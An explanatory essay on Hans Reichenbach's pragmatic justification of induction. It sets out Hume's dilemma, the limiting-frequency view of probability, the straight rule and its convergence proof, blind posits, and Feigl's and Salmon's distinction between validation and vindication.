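# Reichenbach's Pragmatic Justification of Induction and the Convergence Argument

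## Hume's problem and the idea of a limiting frequency

The pragmatic justification of induction is an argument that Hans Reichenbach (1891–1953), a German philosopher of science, published in several versions between 1933 and 1949. Induction here means inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. David Hume had argued in the eighteenth century that no reasoning can show that such inferences lead to true conclusions. Reichenbach agreed, but held that people still have a good reason to rely on induction. He reasoned that anyone who wants to predict needs to know how often things happen in the long run, and that if any method can find those frequencies, induction will.

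Reichenbach studied engineering, physics, mathematics and philosophy, heard Einstein lecture on relativity in Berlin, and taught at the university there from 1926. He edited the journal *Erkenntnis* with Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle. He lost his post when Hitler came to power in 1933, spent five years in Istanbul and then moved to the University of California, Los Angeles (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hans Reichenbach*). His pragmatic justification of induction first appeared in the closing pages of a 1933 *Erkenntnis* article on the logical foundations of probability. He presented it again in *Wahrscheinlichkeitslehre* (1935), a German treatise on probability, and in *Experience and Prediction* (1938), which he wrote in English. *The Theory of Probability* (1949) is a revised English edition of the treatise. An English translation of the 1933 article also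 appeared in 1949 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Hans Reichenbach*).

### Two forms of induction

Someone whose bread has always nourished them expects the next loaf to do the same. Philosophers call this pattern of inference, from "all observed A are B" to "the next A will be B" or the bolder "all A are B", enumerative induction. The conclusion of a deductive argument cannot be false if its premises are true, because it only states what they already contain. The conclusion about the next loaf goes beyond its premises, which makes induction useful but also means it can fail, since someone who has eaten ten thousand good loaves can still be poisoned by the next.

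Often only some of the observed A are B. A second form of induction starts from the observed share and concludes that about the same share of the unobserved A will be B. Hume gives an example in *Of the probability of causes*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Someone has found by long observation that only nineteen of every twenty ships that put to sea return. When this person sees twenty ships leave port, they expect nineteen of them back. Reichenbach called the first form classical induction and the second statistical induction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains that he counted the classical form as a special case of the statistical one, where the observed share is 1.

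### Hume's dilemma

Nobody can tell from a loaf's colour and texture what makes it nourishing. People expect the next loaf to nourish them because similar-looking loaves have done so before. Hume asked what takes the mind from a claim about loaves already eaten to a different claim about one not yet eaten. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, he suggested that if reason made this step, it would have to rely on the principle "that the course of nature continues always uniformly the same", which later writers call the uniformity of nature. This raises the question of what argument could support the principle.

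Hume recognised two kinds of argument. The first is demonstration, as in geometry and arithmetic, where denying the conclusion leads to a contradiction. No demonstration can establish that nature is uniform, because we can easily conceive of nature changing. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the shorter version of his argument, published in 1748, Hume imagined something that falls from the clouds and looks exactly like snow, yet tastes of salt or burns like fire. Such a thing may be very unlikely, but the idea of it is not contradictory.

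The second kind, argument from experience, assumes what it is meant to prove. Its evidence is that nature has been uniform for as long as anyone has kept records, and that people who trusted the future to resemble the past were mostly right. This evidence covers only what has already happened. To extend it to the future, one has to assume that what held in observed cases will hold in unobserved ones, which is the principle at issue. Hume described the attempt as "going in a circle".

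Hume also considered the reply that experience teaches us bread has a hidden power to nourish, and that this power guarantees the effect. He granted the power for the sake of argument, but answered that experience shows only that the particular loaves people ate had it at the time. Concluding that a new loaf with the same crust and crumb has it too is another inference from the observed to the unobserved, which needs the same justification.

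Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* breaks the argument into numbered premises, which helps to show which step people reject. The dilemma ends with the claim that no chain of reasoning leads from the loaves already eaten to the next one. Concluding that the inference is unjustified requires a further premise, that an inference without such a chain has no justification. Scholars disagree over whether Hume took that last step. They also disagree about what he meant by "demonstrative" and "probable" reasoning, and Henderson reads the two horns as reasoning that makes no appeal to observation and reasoning that does. Reichenbach disputes the further premise but does not challenge either horn.

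The dilemma applies to frequencies, as with the ships, as much as to exceptionless regularities, as with bread. Reichenbach wrote in 1938 that Hume had thought only of the case in which one event always follows another. That is unfair to Hume, who in the passage on the ships denied that even "frequent or constant conjunction" gives a reason to infer anything about unobserved objects. But Reichenbach was right that the textbook problem is usually about exceptionless regularities, and his own argument needed to cover frequencies in general.

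Hume explained induction by custom instead of reasoning. After bread has nourished us many times, we come to expect that it will do so again. He did not think anyone should stop eating it. "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point", he wrote, but as a philosopher he still wanted to know the foundation of the inference. Reichenbach had little patience with this division between agent and philosopher. Of course induction is a habit, he replied, and what matters is whether it is a good one for people who have to act. A driver who wants to go right turns the wheel to the right, even though cars do not always follow the wheel. Reichenbach thought that a philosopher who drops his principles whenever he drives is a bad philosopher.

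The problem took a long time to acquire its present standing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hume seldom used the word "induction" and that, apart from the logician John Venn, hardly anyone tied his name to the problem before a group of Cambridge philosophers did so in the early twentieth century. C. D. Broad, one of that group, spoke in 1926 of a skeleton in the cupboard of inductive logic. In 1938 Reichenbach found it astonishing that logicians as clear-headed as Mill, Boole and Venn had passed over Hume's objections. He reduced them to two statements, that there is no logical demonstration that induction is valid and that any demonstration from experience would presuppose what it is meant to show. He thought both would stand as long as there is a scientific philosophy.

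### Relative frequency and its limit

Reichenbach uses some elementary mathematics both to state the problem and to answer it. In a series of events, some of which are of a certain kind, A, the relative frequency of A after n events, written h(n), is the number of A's so far divided by n. If nine coin tosses come up heads, heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, tails, heads, the relative frequency of heads after each toss is 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 3/7, 3/8 and 4/9. The nth event can change the relative frequency by at most 1/n, so the possible change shrinks as n grows.

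A more regular series makes it easier to see the value that such a frequency may be approaching. Suppose every third event is an A, starting with the third, and the series goes on forever. The frequency of A is 3/10, or 0.3, after 10 events and 0.33 after 100.

| Events so far (n) | A's so far | h(n) | Distance from 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.3000 | 0.0333 |
| 65 | 21 | 0.3231 | 0.0103 |
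| 66 | 22 | 0.3333 | 0 |
| 68 | 22 | 0.3235 | 0.0098 |
| 100 | 33 | 0.3300 | 0.0033 |
| 1,000 | 333 | 0.3330 | 0.0003 |

The frequency equals 1/3 after every third event and falls slightly below it in between. In each cycle, the shortfall is largest just before the next A, when it is 2/(3n) after n events. At the 65th event it is still slightly more than 0.01, but from the 66th event on the frequency is always less than 0.01 from 1/3. For a margin of 0.001, the same is true from the 666th event on.

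The frequency h(n) has a limit p if, for any margin however small, there is some point in the series after which h(n) always stays within that margin of p. Smaller margins may need later points. The events themselves need not settle for the frequency to have a limit. In the example they alternate forever, and in a series of coin tosses they may follow no pattern at all.

In some series, the frequency of an event has no limit. Suppose a series begins with one A, followed by two events that are not A, then four A's, then eight that are not, with each block twice as long as the one before. The frequency of A is 1/3 after 3 events, 5/7 after 7, 1/3 again after 15, and 21/31 after 31. It keeps swinging between 1/3 and roughly 2/3 because each block is long enough to outweigh all the earlier ones.

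### Probability as a limit

The mathematics of probability gives rules for calculating with probabilities but leaves open what a probability is. An interpretation of probability is an account of what makes probability statements true. Examples of such statements in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) include a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow and a probability of roughly 0.0004 that a radium atom decays within a year. Reichenbach held the frequency interpretation, on which a probability is the limit of a relative frequency. The probability of throwing a six is 1/6 if the share of sixes among the throws has the limit 1/6 as the throwing goes on. A probability statement always relates two classes, here the throws and the sixes, and concerns a series in a definite order. The definition does not require randomness. In *Philosophical Foundations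 of Probability* (1949), Reichenbach included series in which two kinds of event alternate regularly. So if a given kind of event occurs exactly every third time, its probability is 1/3, even though anyone who has spotted the pattern can predict each event.

This view appealed to him because it turned the laws of probability into arithmetic. If 20 percent of the events in a series are of one kind and 15 percent of another, and no event is of both kinds, then 35 percent are of one kind or the other. The proportions add in this way after any number of events, so their limits add too. The addition rule therefore needs no special principle of rational belief to support it.

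As a young man Reichenbach had thought that such a principle was necessary. His 1915 doctoral thesis, written under the influence of Kant, held that experience cannot establish that events follow a probability distribution, because empirical knowledge already depends on that claim. By 1930 he had replaced it with the principle of induction, and he argued that denying this principle is self-contradictory, because the denial is itself a prediction about frequencies. Despite the change of vocabulary, Benedictus and Dieks (2013), in *Reichenbach's Transcendental Probability*, recognise features of the Kantian thesis in his later work.

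The limiting frequency has serious problems as a definition of probability. In *Relative frequencies*, van Fraassen (1979) wrote that the definition "cannot be true". Two kinds of event can each have a limiting frequency while their joint occurrence has none. And if we treat each event in an endless series as its own kind, every kind has a limiting frequency of 0, because it occurs only once, yet together the kinds make up the whole series, whose frequency is 1. Standard probability theory requires the probabilities of the kinds to add up to the probability of the whole. In *Notes to Hans Reichenbach*, Glymour and Eberhardt (2025) are convinced by van Fraassen's argument that much of scientific inference would be lost without that requirement. These difficulties count against limits as an account of everything scientists mean by "probability", but the argument about induction needs only that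 series of events sometimes have limiting frequencies and that these are worth knowing. Reichenbach suggested in a letter to Bertrand Russell that limits are simply a mathematical device for justifying inductive procedures.

### Why the frequency view needs induction

On the frequency view, every probability statement raises Hume's problem, because the limit belongs to the whole series and an observer only ever sees the beginning of it. Suppose someone has watched the every-third-event series for 100 events and counted 33 A's. Every later event could still be an A, in which case the frequency would be 0.933 after 1,000 events and 0.993 after 10,000, and the limit would be 1. If no A ever occurred again, the limit would be 0, and other continuations would give any value in between. A longer record would not help, since even a billion observed events are compatible with every limit from 0 to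 1.

This is the first horn of Hume's dilemma in numerical form. The second horn arises if the observer appeals to many similar series they have seen, whose frequencies remained stable after the first hundred events. Those observations are of other series, and applying them to this one is another induction.

Reichenbach also cannot answer Hume by claiming only that the next loaf will *probably* nourish, though some philosophers have hoped that pure reasoning could at least show an inductive conclusion to be likely. On the frequency view, "probably" refers to a long-run share of loaves, most of them uneaten, so the weaker claim needs induction as much as the stronger one. Reichenbach also rejected the idea that we can work out probabilities from the symmetry of a die before anyone has thrown it.

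Reichenbach put the difficulty in terms of two jobs that a frequency does. The observed frequency is the evidence for a probability statement, and a frequency that takes in future events is what the statement means. Getting from the first to the second is induction, and he wrote the step down as a formula, which he called the principle of induction. After n events with observed frequency h(n), one assumes that for every later stage s

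h(n) − ε ≤ h(s) ≤ h(n) + ε

where ε is some small number. If one adds that the frequency will eventually settle within any margin, however small, the assumption becomes the hypothesis that there is a limit and that it lies close to the frequency already observed. With h(n) equal to 1 the formula covers Hume's bread, and with 19/20 it covers the ships. Reichenbach conceded that nobody can prove the formula in either of Hume's two ways, and asked whether there is anything better to bet on than the frequency observed so far.

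## Reichenbach's argument that induction is the best wager

Reichenbach concluded that there is no better bet than the observed frequency. He argued that anyone who keeps betting on it, and updates the bet as new events come in, will get as close as they like to the right value, if there is one.

### What a justification has to show

In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, an extract from his 1938 book, Reichenbach examines how Hume got from his dilemma to the claim that induction has no justification. Reichenbach thought Hume had assumed that a justification must show the conclusion to be true, and he rejected that assumption. A proof that the next loaf will nourish us would justify expecting it to, but something short of a proof could also be a justification. Proof is therefore a sufficient condition for justification but not a necessary one.

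Reichenbach illustrated this with a seriously ill patient. The doctor does not know whether an operation will save the patient, but knows that if anything will, an operation will. The patient then has a good reason to choose the operation, even without knowing that it will work. The doctor's statement is no evidence that the patient will recover, since it could be true whether nine in ten such patients survived or one in a thousand did.

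The example leaves out the operation's drawbacks. A patient who faced great pain for a tiny chance of survival might reasonably refuse. Reichenbach thought that people who act cannot refuse to predict in the same way. He wrote that a passive person can wait for whatever happens, but a person who wants to secure food, a home and the success of their work has to gamble on the future.

Reichenbach himself pointed out a more important difference between the two cases. The doctor knows from what happened to earlier patients that only an operation could help, so this knowledge depends on induction. An argument for induction that used such knowledge would be circular in the way Hume described. Reichenbach therefore had to show, without using induction, that induction will work if anything will.

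It helped Reichenbach's argument that he treated induction as a rule to follow, not a claim about the world. Herbert Feigl similarly argued in *The Logical Character of the Principle of Induction* (1934) that the principle is not a proposition, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is true. He compared it to the rule of logic that lets us assert "q" once we have established "if p then q" and "p". Feigl, who was close to the Vienna Circle, had read the paper at a meeting in Ann Arbor in March 1932, before Reichenbach's argument appeared in print. In a closing note, he wrote that Reichenbach had since published essentially the same solution and had finally accepted the Viennese criticisms.

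But Reichenbach's version proves more than Feigl's. Feigl's rule was to look for as much order as possible and to generalise it with as little arbitrariness as possible. He said that this is simply what people mean by seeking knowledge, and he did not try to prove that following the rule would succeed. Reichenbach chose a much more specific rule and goal, so he could prove a connection between them.

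### The aim of induction

In Reichenbach's view, people use induction to look for series in which the relative frequency of some kind of event has a limit. He found the usual description of the aim, foreseeing the future, too vague to work with. Prediction requires probabilities, which on the frequency view are limits, so someone who knows the limits knows everything that prediction requires.

Reichenbach considered finding the limits of relative frequencies a broader aim than foreseeing the future, though it may look narrower. He reasoned that anyone who could find all the limits would know the statistical regularities, like the return of the ships, as well as the exceptionless ones.

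The two aims do not match as neatly as Reichenbach suggested. If every loaf nourishes, the limit of the frequency of nourishing loaves is 1. But the limit is also 1 if the 10th, 100th and 1,000th loaves are poisonous, and so on for every power of ten. After 10,000 loaves, four would have been poisonous and the frequency would be 0.9996. A limit of 1 therefore allows exceptions to continue forever, as long as they become extremely rare. Knowing the limit would not answer Hume's question about whether the next loaf will nourish us.

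Reichenbach called a world "predictable" if it has enough order for people to find series with a limit, even if other series in it have none. He admitted that we do not know whether our world is predictable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded the claim that frequencies converge as a more precise version of the uniformity of nature. Because of Hume's critique of induction, he could not take this claim as a premise. He therefore considered both possibilities, a world with limits and a world without them.

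### The straight rule and the proof that it converges

To posit something is to act as if it is true without knowing whether it is. A gambler who bets on a horse, for example, acts as if it will win without asserting that it will. Reichenbach's rule for induction is to posit, after n events, that the limit is h(n), the frequency observed so far, and to replace this posit with the new frequency as more events occur. Philosophers now call this the straight rule.

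When Reichenbach restated the rule in *The Theory of Probability*, he limited it to cases where the observer knows nothing about how probable the different possible limits are. Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag in which almost all the coins are fair, tosses it once and gets heads. Under the straight rule, they would posit that the coin will always land heads. But the rule does not apply to them, because they know what is in the bag.

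A method finds a limit if, for any margin however small, its posits eventually come within that margin of the limit and stay there. The posits do not have to equal the limit exactly. Some limits are irrational numbers, such as 1/√2, and no observed frequency can equal one of these, because a frequency is always a ratio of two whole numbers. The person using the method does not have to know when the posits have come within a given margin to stay.

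The proof that the straight rule finds the limit takes only a few lines. Suppose that a series has the limit p, and choose any margin ε. By the definition of a limit, there is some number N such that

|h(n) − p| < ε for every n ≥ N.

The posit of the straight rule after n events is h(n). Therefore, from the Nth event on, every posit lies within ε of p.

The proof is short because the result is already contained in the definition of a limit. If a frequency has a limit, the observed frequencies come close to some value and stay close to it, and the observed frequencies are the posits. The proof uses no facts about the world, so it does not rely on induction. It also does not show how to work out N. In the series where every third event is an A, we know that N is 66 for a margin of 0.01 only because we know how the series continues. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reichenbach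 admitted that nothing follows about the speed of convergence without further assumptions.

His formula for the principle of induction, on which all later frequencies stay within ε of h(n), is a slightly stronger claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that this prediction also eventually becomes true and remains true if the series has a limit. After some event, every frequency is within ε/2 of the limit, so any two frequencies after that event are within ε of each other.

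Before that point, the predictions can fail again and again. Suppose that after each of the nine coin tosses in the earlier example, an observer predicts that the frequency of heads will always stay within 0.05 of its present value. After the third toss the frequency is 2/3, so they predict that it will stay between 0.617 and 0.717, but the fourth toss brings it down to 0.5. They then predict a frequency between 0.45 and 0.55, and the fifth toss takes it up to 0.6. By the ninth toss, all eight earlier predictions have proved false.

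If the tosses have a limiting frequency, only finitely many such failures will occur. After the last one, the observer's predictions will hold forever. The observer can never confirm this, because each prediction covers endlessly many future tosses, though a single toss can show that a prediction was false. Reichenbach called the procedure "self-corrective" and compared it to trial and error.

### A rule that never finds the limit

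Not every rule that uses the observed frequency finds the limit. Reichenbach imagined someone who always posits the observed frequency plus a fixed amount. Suppose the amount is 0.1. In the series where every third event is an A, the limit is 1/3, and the two rules give the following posits.

| Events so far (n) | Straight rule | Distance from 1/3 | Observed frequency plus 0.1 | Distance from 1/3 |
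|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2000 | 0.1333 | 0.3000 | 0.0333 |
| 8 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.3500 | 0.0167 |
| 11 | 0.2727 | 0.0606 | 0.3727 | 0.0394 |
| 14 | 0.2857 | 0.0476 | 0.3857 | 0.0524 |
| 100 | 0.3300 | 0.0033 | 0.4300 | 0.0967 |
| 1,000 | 0.3330 | 0.0003 | 0.4330 | 0.0997 |

At the start, the person who adds 0.1 sometimes does better, because the observed frequency is a little too low and the extra 0.1 makes up for it. After eight events their posit is only 0.0167 from the limit, while the straight rule's is 0.0833 away. From the twelfth event on, the straight rule is always closer. The posits of the person who adds 0.1 settle near 0.433, so they remain about 0.1 above the limit of 1/3 however many events that person observes.

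The same thing happens in every series that has a limit, for any fixed amount c other than zero. At some point, the observed frequency comes within |c|/2 of the limit and stays there. From then on, adding c to the observed frequency gives a posit that is more than |c|/2 away from the limit. So anyone who follows such a rule will fail to find the limit of any series.

Other methods find some limits and miss others. Someone who always posits 1/2, without looking at any events, will be right about a fair coin from the first toss but wrong forever about a series whose limit is 1/3, so their success depends on luck. The straight rule finds the limit whatever it is, and we can prove this knowing only that the series has one.

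### Blind posits

The proof is about a whole run of posits, but people act on one posit at a time. Suppose someone has watched 100 events in the every-third series, counted 33 A's, and posited 0.33. They would like to know how close this is to the limit, but the proof does not establish whether the frequency has settled within a given margin of the limit by the 100th event. An exactly correct posit does not show that it has settled either. In this series, the straight rule gives exactly 1/3 after three events but 0.2 after five.

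Reichenbach explained this observer's position by comparing two kinds of bet. If we posit that a fair die will not land on one, we know how good the posit is, because the die lands on another number in five throws out of six. He called 5/6 the weight of the posit, and he called a posit with a known weight an appraised posit. We can use weights to price bets. In his example, a creditor who needs money today sells a debt to someone else. If four in five such debtors pay, a debt of 100 dollars is worth about 80.

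A person who posits that the limit is 0.33 does not know how often similar posits turn out to be right. Reichenbach called such a posit blind, and it may be a rather bad one even if it is the best available.

Collecting more series can sometimes turn a blind posit into an appraised one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone measures the gravitational constant in ten places, nine of which give a value very close to the expected one. They can then assign a weight of 9/10 to the posit that such a measurement gives roughly the right value. But this assumes that the proportion among these ten series will also hold for others, which is a new blind posit about series of measurements. They could appraise that one too by collecting many groups of series, but this would require yet another blind posit, so the highest-level posit is always blind.

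We likewise know that the die lands on each number about one time in six only because people have counted throws and posited that the frequencies will persist. Reichenbach accepted that the whole system of scientific knowledge is therefore a blind posit, and that even the simplest everyday expectations, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow, share this uncertainty. He wrote in *The Theory of Probability*, as quoted by Benedictus and Dieks, "As blind men we face the future: but we feel a path."

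### The method of anticipation

Someone who follows the straight rule makes a posit, observes more events, and corrects the posit to fit the new frequency. Reichenbach called this the method of anticipation. A person who posits h(n) acts as though the series had already reached the point after which the frequency stays close to its limit. If this is too early, later events will move the frequency away from h(n), and they will correct their posit and again act as though the series had settled. If there is a limit, they will eventually be right, and from then on their corrections will stay within whatever margin they chose.

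He concluded that we can justify the procedure of making and correcting posits, but not any single posit. He had first tried to say that the observed frequency is a necessary condition for finding the limit, but saw that this cannot be true of a single frequency. Nothing connects the 0.2 observed after five events with the limit of 1/3, and the person in the table above who added 0.1 had a better posit at that moment. The straight rule is better only because of what happens if both people continue.

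This is why Reichenbach needed the idea of a posit. An observer who claimed that 0.33 is the limit could not support the claim. By betting on 0.33, they commit to acting on it for now and changing it later. In his Berkeley paper, Reichenbach wrote that his solution requires us to reinterpret the statements of science as the best posits we can make rather than as assertions of truth.

A posit made today then gets its support from the procedure it belongs to. The reason to bet on 0.33 rather than 0.43 is that people who always bet on the observed frequency will find the limit if there is one, while people who always add 0.1 will not. This is a reason to choose the procedure, which requires a bet on 0.33, but it does not show that 0.33 is closer to the limit than 0.43 in this case. The convergence proof does not settle whether this is enough for someone who has to act today and will not see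 the rest of the series.

### The argument in numbered steps

Reichenbach did not number his premises. Later philosophers have, and their versions come to roughly the following.

1. Either the frequency has a limit or it does not.
2. If it has a limit, the straight rule finds it.
3. If it has no limit, no method finds one.
4. Therefore, if any method finds the limit, the straight rule does, so the straight rule does as well as any other method.

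Premise 1 is true of any series because every statement is either true or not. It leaves open which of the two possibilities is the case, so it does not assume that nature is uniform.

Premise 2 is the result of the convergence proof and follows logically from the definitions of a limit and the straight rule. It would still hold in a world where no series had a limit, because it is conditional on a limit existing.

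Premise 3 is also a logical truth if the goal is to find limits, because no method can find a limit that does not exist. In the earlier series, where each block is twice as long as the one before, someone using the straight rule would keep correcting their posits up and down by about a third forever. Another method might produce steadier posits, but they would not be closer to a limit, since the series has none.

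None of the premises depends on facts we could learn only by observation, but Reichenbach did have to choose the aim. Premise 3 fails if the aim is to predict individual events, because someone who knew how the series of blocks was constructed could predict every event in it correctly. Briesen considers this the most serious objection to the argument (*In Defence of Science*).

Changing the aim also affects premise 2. In the every-third series, a person who knows only that the limit is 1/3 does best to bet against A each time, and will lose every third bet. Someone who has spotted the pattern will never lose. Reichenbach could reply that the first person has applied the straight rule to the wrong series. If they consider only the events that come directly after two events that are not A, they will find that all of them are A's, so the frequency is 1. This works only if the person thinks to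 look at those events, because the straight rule determines what to posit about a chosen series but not which series to choose.

If we do accept Reichenbach's aim, we can compare methods by what happens in each of the two possible cases.

| Method | The series has a limit | The series has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Straight rule | Always finds it | Nothing to find |
| Observed frequency plus 0.1 | Never finds it | Nothing to find |
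| Always positing 1/2 | Finds it only if it is 1/2 | Nothing to find |
| A method about which nobody has proved anything | May or may not find it | Nothing to find |

If a limit exists, no method is better than the straight rule at finding it in the end, and many are worse. If there is no limit, the choice of method makes no difference. This holds however unlikely a limit is, so even someone who put the chance at one in a million would have no reason to prefer a different method. They would have a reason to give up only if they knew that there was no limit, and nobody knows that. Hume believed that we cannot justify induction because we do not know that it will succeed. Reichenbach replied that we would be unable to justify it only if we knew that it would fail.

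Briesen explains Reichenbach's conclusion by distinguishing reliable methods from optimal ones. A reliable method leads from true premises to true conclusions most of the time. An optimal method is never worse than the alternatives and may be better. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show that induction is reliable, but argued that it is optimal. A method can be optimal and still fail every time, if every other method also fails.

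The word "optimal" here refers only to whether a method eventually finds the limit, not to how quickly. The person who added 0.1 was ahead after five events, and another method could be ahead after five million. The argument also compares methods of prediction only with each other, not with making no predictions, so it matters that Reichenbach thought people who act have to make predictions.

### From "necessary condition" to "if any method"

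Reichenbach first said that using induction is a necessary condition for finding limits, as in the example of the patient whom only an operation can save. He then acknowledged that other methods might find them too. A clairvoyant could name the right value before the series began. Some rules also add a correction to the observed frequency, as in the example with 0.1, but the correction shrinks to zero as events accumulate. Anyone who follows one of these rules will find every limit that a follower of the straight rule finds. The straight rule is therefore not necessary for finding a limit.

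He corrected himself in the same section of the book. The accurate statement, he wrote, is that if any method leads to the limit, the straight rule will too. To change the patient's situation to match, suppose that a drug also cures some patients, and that an operation would cure every patient the drug cures. An operation is then no longer the only thing that can save the patient, but if anything can, an operation can. That is enough for the patient to be sure that choosing the operation does not give up a chance of survival.

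Reichenbach kept the phrase "necessary condition" but applied it to the success of the straight rule. A series cannot have a limit unless the rule would find it, so the rule's success is necessary for a limit to exist. This restates premise 2, and is easy to confuse with the false claim that people must use the rule to find the limit. Benedictus and Dieks avoid the confusion by summarising the argument as the conditional that if a limit exists, using induction will lead us to it, which makes induction sufficient for finding the limit when there is one.

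His later writings are not consistent on this point. In his Berkeley paper, published in 1949, Reichenbach again said that using induction fulfills a necessary condition of success. He compared it to Magellan's search for a passage through the Americas. Magellan could not know that there was a passage, but to find one he had to keep sailing along the coast. The comparison captures the uncertainty, because Magellan acted reasonably without any guarantee of success. But it is misleading about the alternatives, since Magellan had no other way to find a passage, and people looking for a limit have many. In *The Rise of Scientific Philosophy* (1951), quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he made the more careful claim that "if your aim can be reached, you will reach it that way".

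The careful form of the argument supports the straight rule against any method that might miss the limit, such as guessing, always adding 0.1 to the observed frequency, or trusting an untested clairvoyant. It gives no reason to prefer the straight rule to rules with a shrinking correction, which are just as certain to find the limit. Reichenbach thought this mattered little, because all these rules eventually converge on the same value.

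## How justifying a rule by its purpose differs from deductive proof

Reichenbach used a deductive proof to defend a non-deductive rule. Comparing his proof with those logicians give for arguments and for rules of logic helps show how much a proof of this kind can achieve.

The most familiar use of a proof is to establish a conclusion. For example, if the tide is in, the boat is afloat; the tide is in; therefore the boat is afloat. The conclusion is about this boat at this moment, and anyone who knows that both premises are true can rely on it. If either premise is false, the argument gives no reason to think that the boat is afloat.

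Logicians can also prove something about the rule behind the argument without knowing anything about boats. The rule, modus ponens, lets us infer q from "if p then q" and p, whatever statements p and q are. In elementary logic, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. Since p and q can each be true or false, there are four cases to check.

| p | q | if p then q | Are both premises true? |
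|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes |
| true | false | false | no |
| false | true | true | no |
| false | false | true | no |

Both premises are true only in the first row, where q is also true, so modus ponens never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Inferring p from "if p then q" and q looks similar but is a fallacy, because in the third row both premises are true and p is false. This could happen if the tide is out but the boat is afloat because someone has moved it to deeper water.

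Nobody can prove that the straight rule always leads from true premises to true conclusions. Someone who has counted 33 A's in 100 events posits a limit of 0.33, but a correct count is compatible with any limit from 0 to 1. Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher who had studied with Reichenbach, argued that no inductive rule could have such a proof. He imagined an urn from which someone has drawn several licorice-flavoured black balls. The conclusion that every black ball in the urn tastes of licorice goes beyond this evidence, and a single tasteless black ball would make it false. Adding the premise that balls of the same colour in this urn always have the same flavour would make the argument valid, but only because the premises would then contain the conclusion. A rule that could never lead from true premises to a false conclusion could not take us beyond what we have observed.

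Reichenbach instead proved that his rule will achieve an aim if the aim is achievable. Like the doctor's advice to the patient, such a proof gives a good reason to follow the rule but no evidence that the rule will succeed.

In *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, Huber states that a series has a given limit if and only if the posits of the straight rule converge to it. The convergence proof shows that the posits converge to the limit if there is one. The converse holds because the posits are the observed frequencies, so any value they converge to is the limit. A person who always posits 1/2 has no such assurance, since their posits converge even when the series has no limit. Logicians want a system of deductive rules to be correct, allowing only inferences that preserve truth, and complete, allowing all of them. Huber argues that the straight rule has the equivalent of both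 properties for the aim of finding limits.

### A proof that consists of tautologies

In 1938, Reichenbach wrote that inductive inference is not a tautology, although the proof that it gives the best posit relies only on tautologies. A tautology is a statement that is true whether its parts are true or false. For example, "If p, and if p then q, then q" is true in all four rows of its truth table. Reichenbach also used the word for mathematical truths, which he thought also gave no information about the world.

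The convergence proof is deductive, because its result is already contained in the definition of a limit. Positing a limiting frequency of 0.33 after 100 events is not a tautology, because the posit could be wrong.

This distinction mattered to Reichenbach because he was an empiricist. He held that all knowledge of the world comes from experience and that logic only rearranges what we already know. Empiricists who thought this did not have to explain how pure reason could discover facts about nature, but they did have to explain how rearranging what we know could justify an inference to something new. Reichenbach answered that we only posit the new statement, without asserting it, and that we can prove that making such posits serves the aim of knowledge. He had demanded a defence of induction that holds as well as the justification of deductive logic. His proof is as certain as a truth table,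 but it does not show that any particular posit is true.

Reichenbach's justification does not show that any given inductive conclusion is true, or even probable. Suppose every third event in a series is an A for the first million events, but nine in ten are A's after that, so the limit is 0.9. Someone who follows the straight rule will posit values close to 1/3 for the first million events, and will not come within 0.1 of the limit until they have seen about 5.7 million. The convergence proof holds for this series and for one in which every third event is always an A. Someone who has seen only 100 events cannot use the proof to tell which of the two series they are watching, so it gives them no reason to think that 0.33 is close to the limit. The proof also does not give the posit a probability, which is why Reichenbach called such posits blind.

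### Validation and vindication

In *De Principiis Non Disputandum* (1950), Feigl distinguished two kinds of justification, validation and vindication. The paper dealt with ethics as well as the principles of deduction and induction, as Feigl noted in *Validation and Vindication* (1981). In *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* (1957), Salmon used the distinction to defend Reichenbach's approach.

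To validate an inference is to show that it follows an accepted rule, and to validate a rule is to derive it from other accepted rules or principles. For example, we can validate an argument by pointing out that it follows modus ponens. Validation has to stop at rules that we cannot derive from anything more basic. To vindicate a rule, a policy or an action is to show that it is well suited to achieving some end. We can therefore vindicate even the most basic rules, but a vindication gives a reason to follow them only to people who want that end.

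On this view, the truth table vindicates modus ponens. People who reason want to avoid moving from truth to falsehood, and the table shows that modus ponens never does this. The straight rule is also justified by an aim, but we can prove less about it. Modus ponens always achieves its aim, while the straight rule is certain to do so only if the series has a limit.

Huber takes this idea further by arguing that all norms depend on ends. We say that Emmy ought not to smoke because we assume that she does not want lung cancer. In the same way, people ought to follow the rules of deductive logic if they want to reason in a way that necessarily preserves truth. Someone who did not want to know anything would not need to follow any logic. If Huber is right, Reichenbach's argument is the proper kind of justification for a rule rather than a substitute for one, because every such justification depends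 on an end.

Feigl had already outlined much of this in his 1934 paper, where he compared the principle of induction to rules of logic. The Harvard logician Sheffer called such rules "prescripts" to distinguish them from the axioms of a deductive system, which describe something. Feigl thought we can understand both kinds of rule only by considering what they contribute to the goal of science. But he wrote that the analogy "breaks down" at one point, because nothing about the principle of induction guarantees that it will succeed. In this paper he used the word "vindication" for other philosophers' failed attempts to prove that induction is trustworthy, and only later for what he offered in their place.

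### What justifies deduction?

Reichenbach's argument relies on deduction, so a critic can ask what justifies deduction. Salmon replied that we can establish a deductive system before we know anything about the world, and that it is justified because it cannot lead from true premises to false conclusions. He saw nothing wrong with using an already justified method to justify another.

But the reasoning about the truth table also uses modus ponens. We reason that if both premises are true, we are in the first row; both premises are true; so we are in the first row. Someone who doubted modus ponens would have no reason to accept this. In 1976 the British philosopher Susan Haack posed a counterpart of Hume's dilemma for deduction. She argued that a deductive justification of deduction would be circular and an inductive one too weak, because it would show only that deduction usually preserves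 truth.

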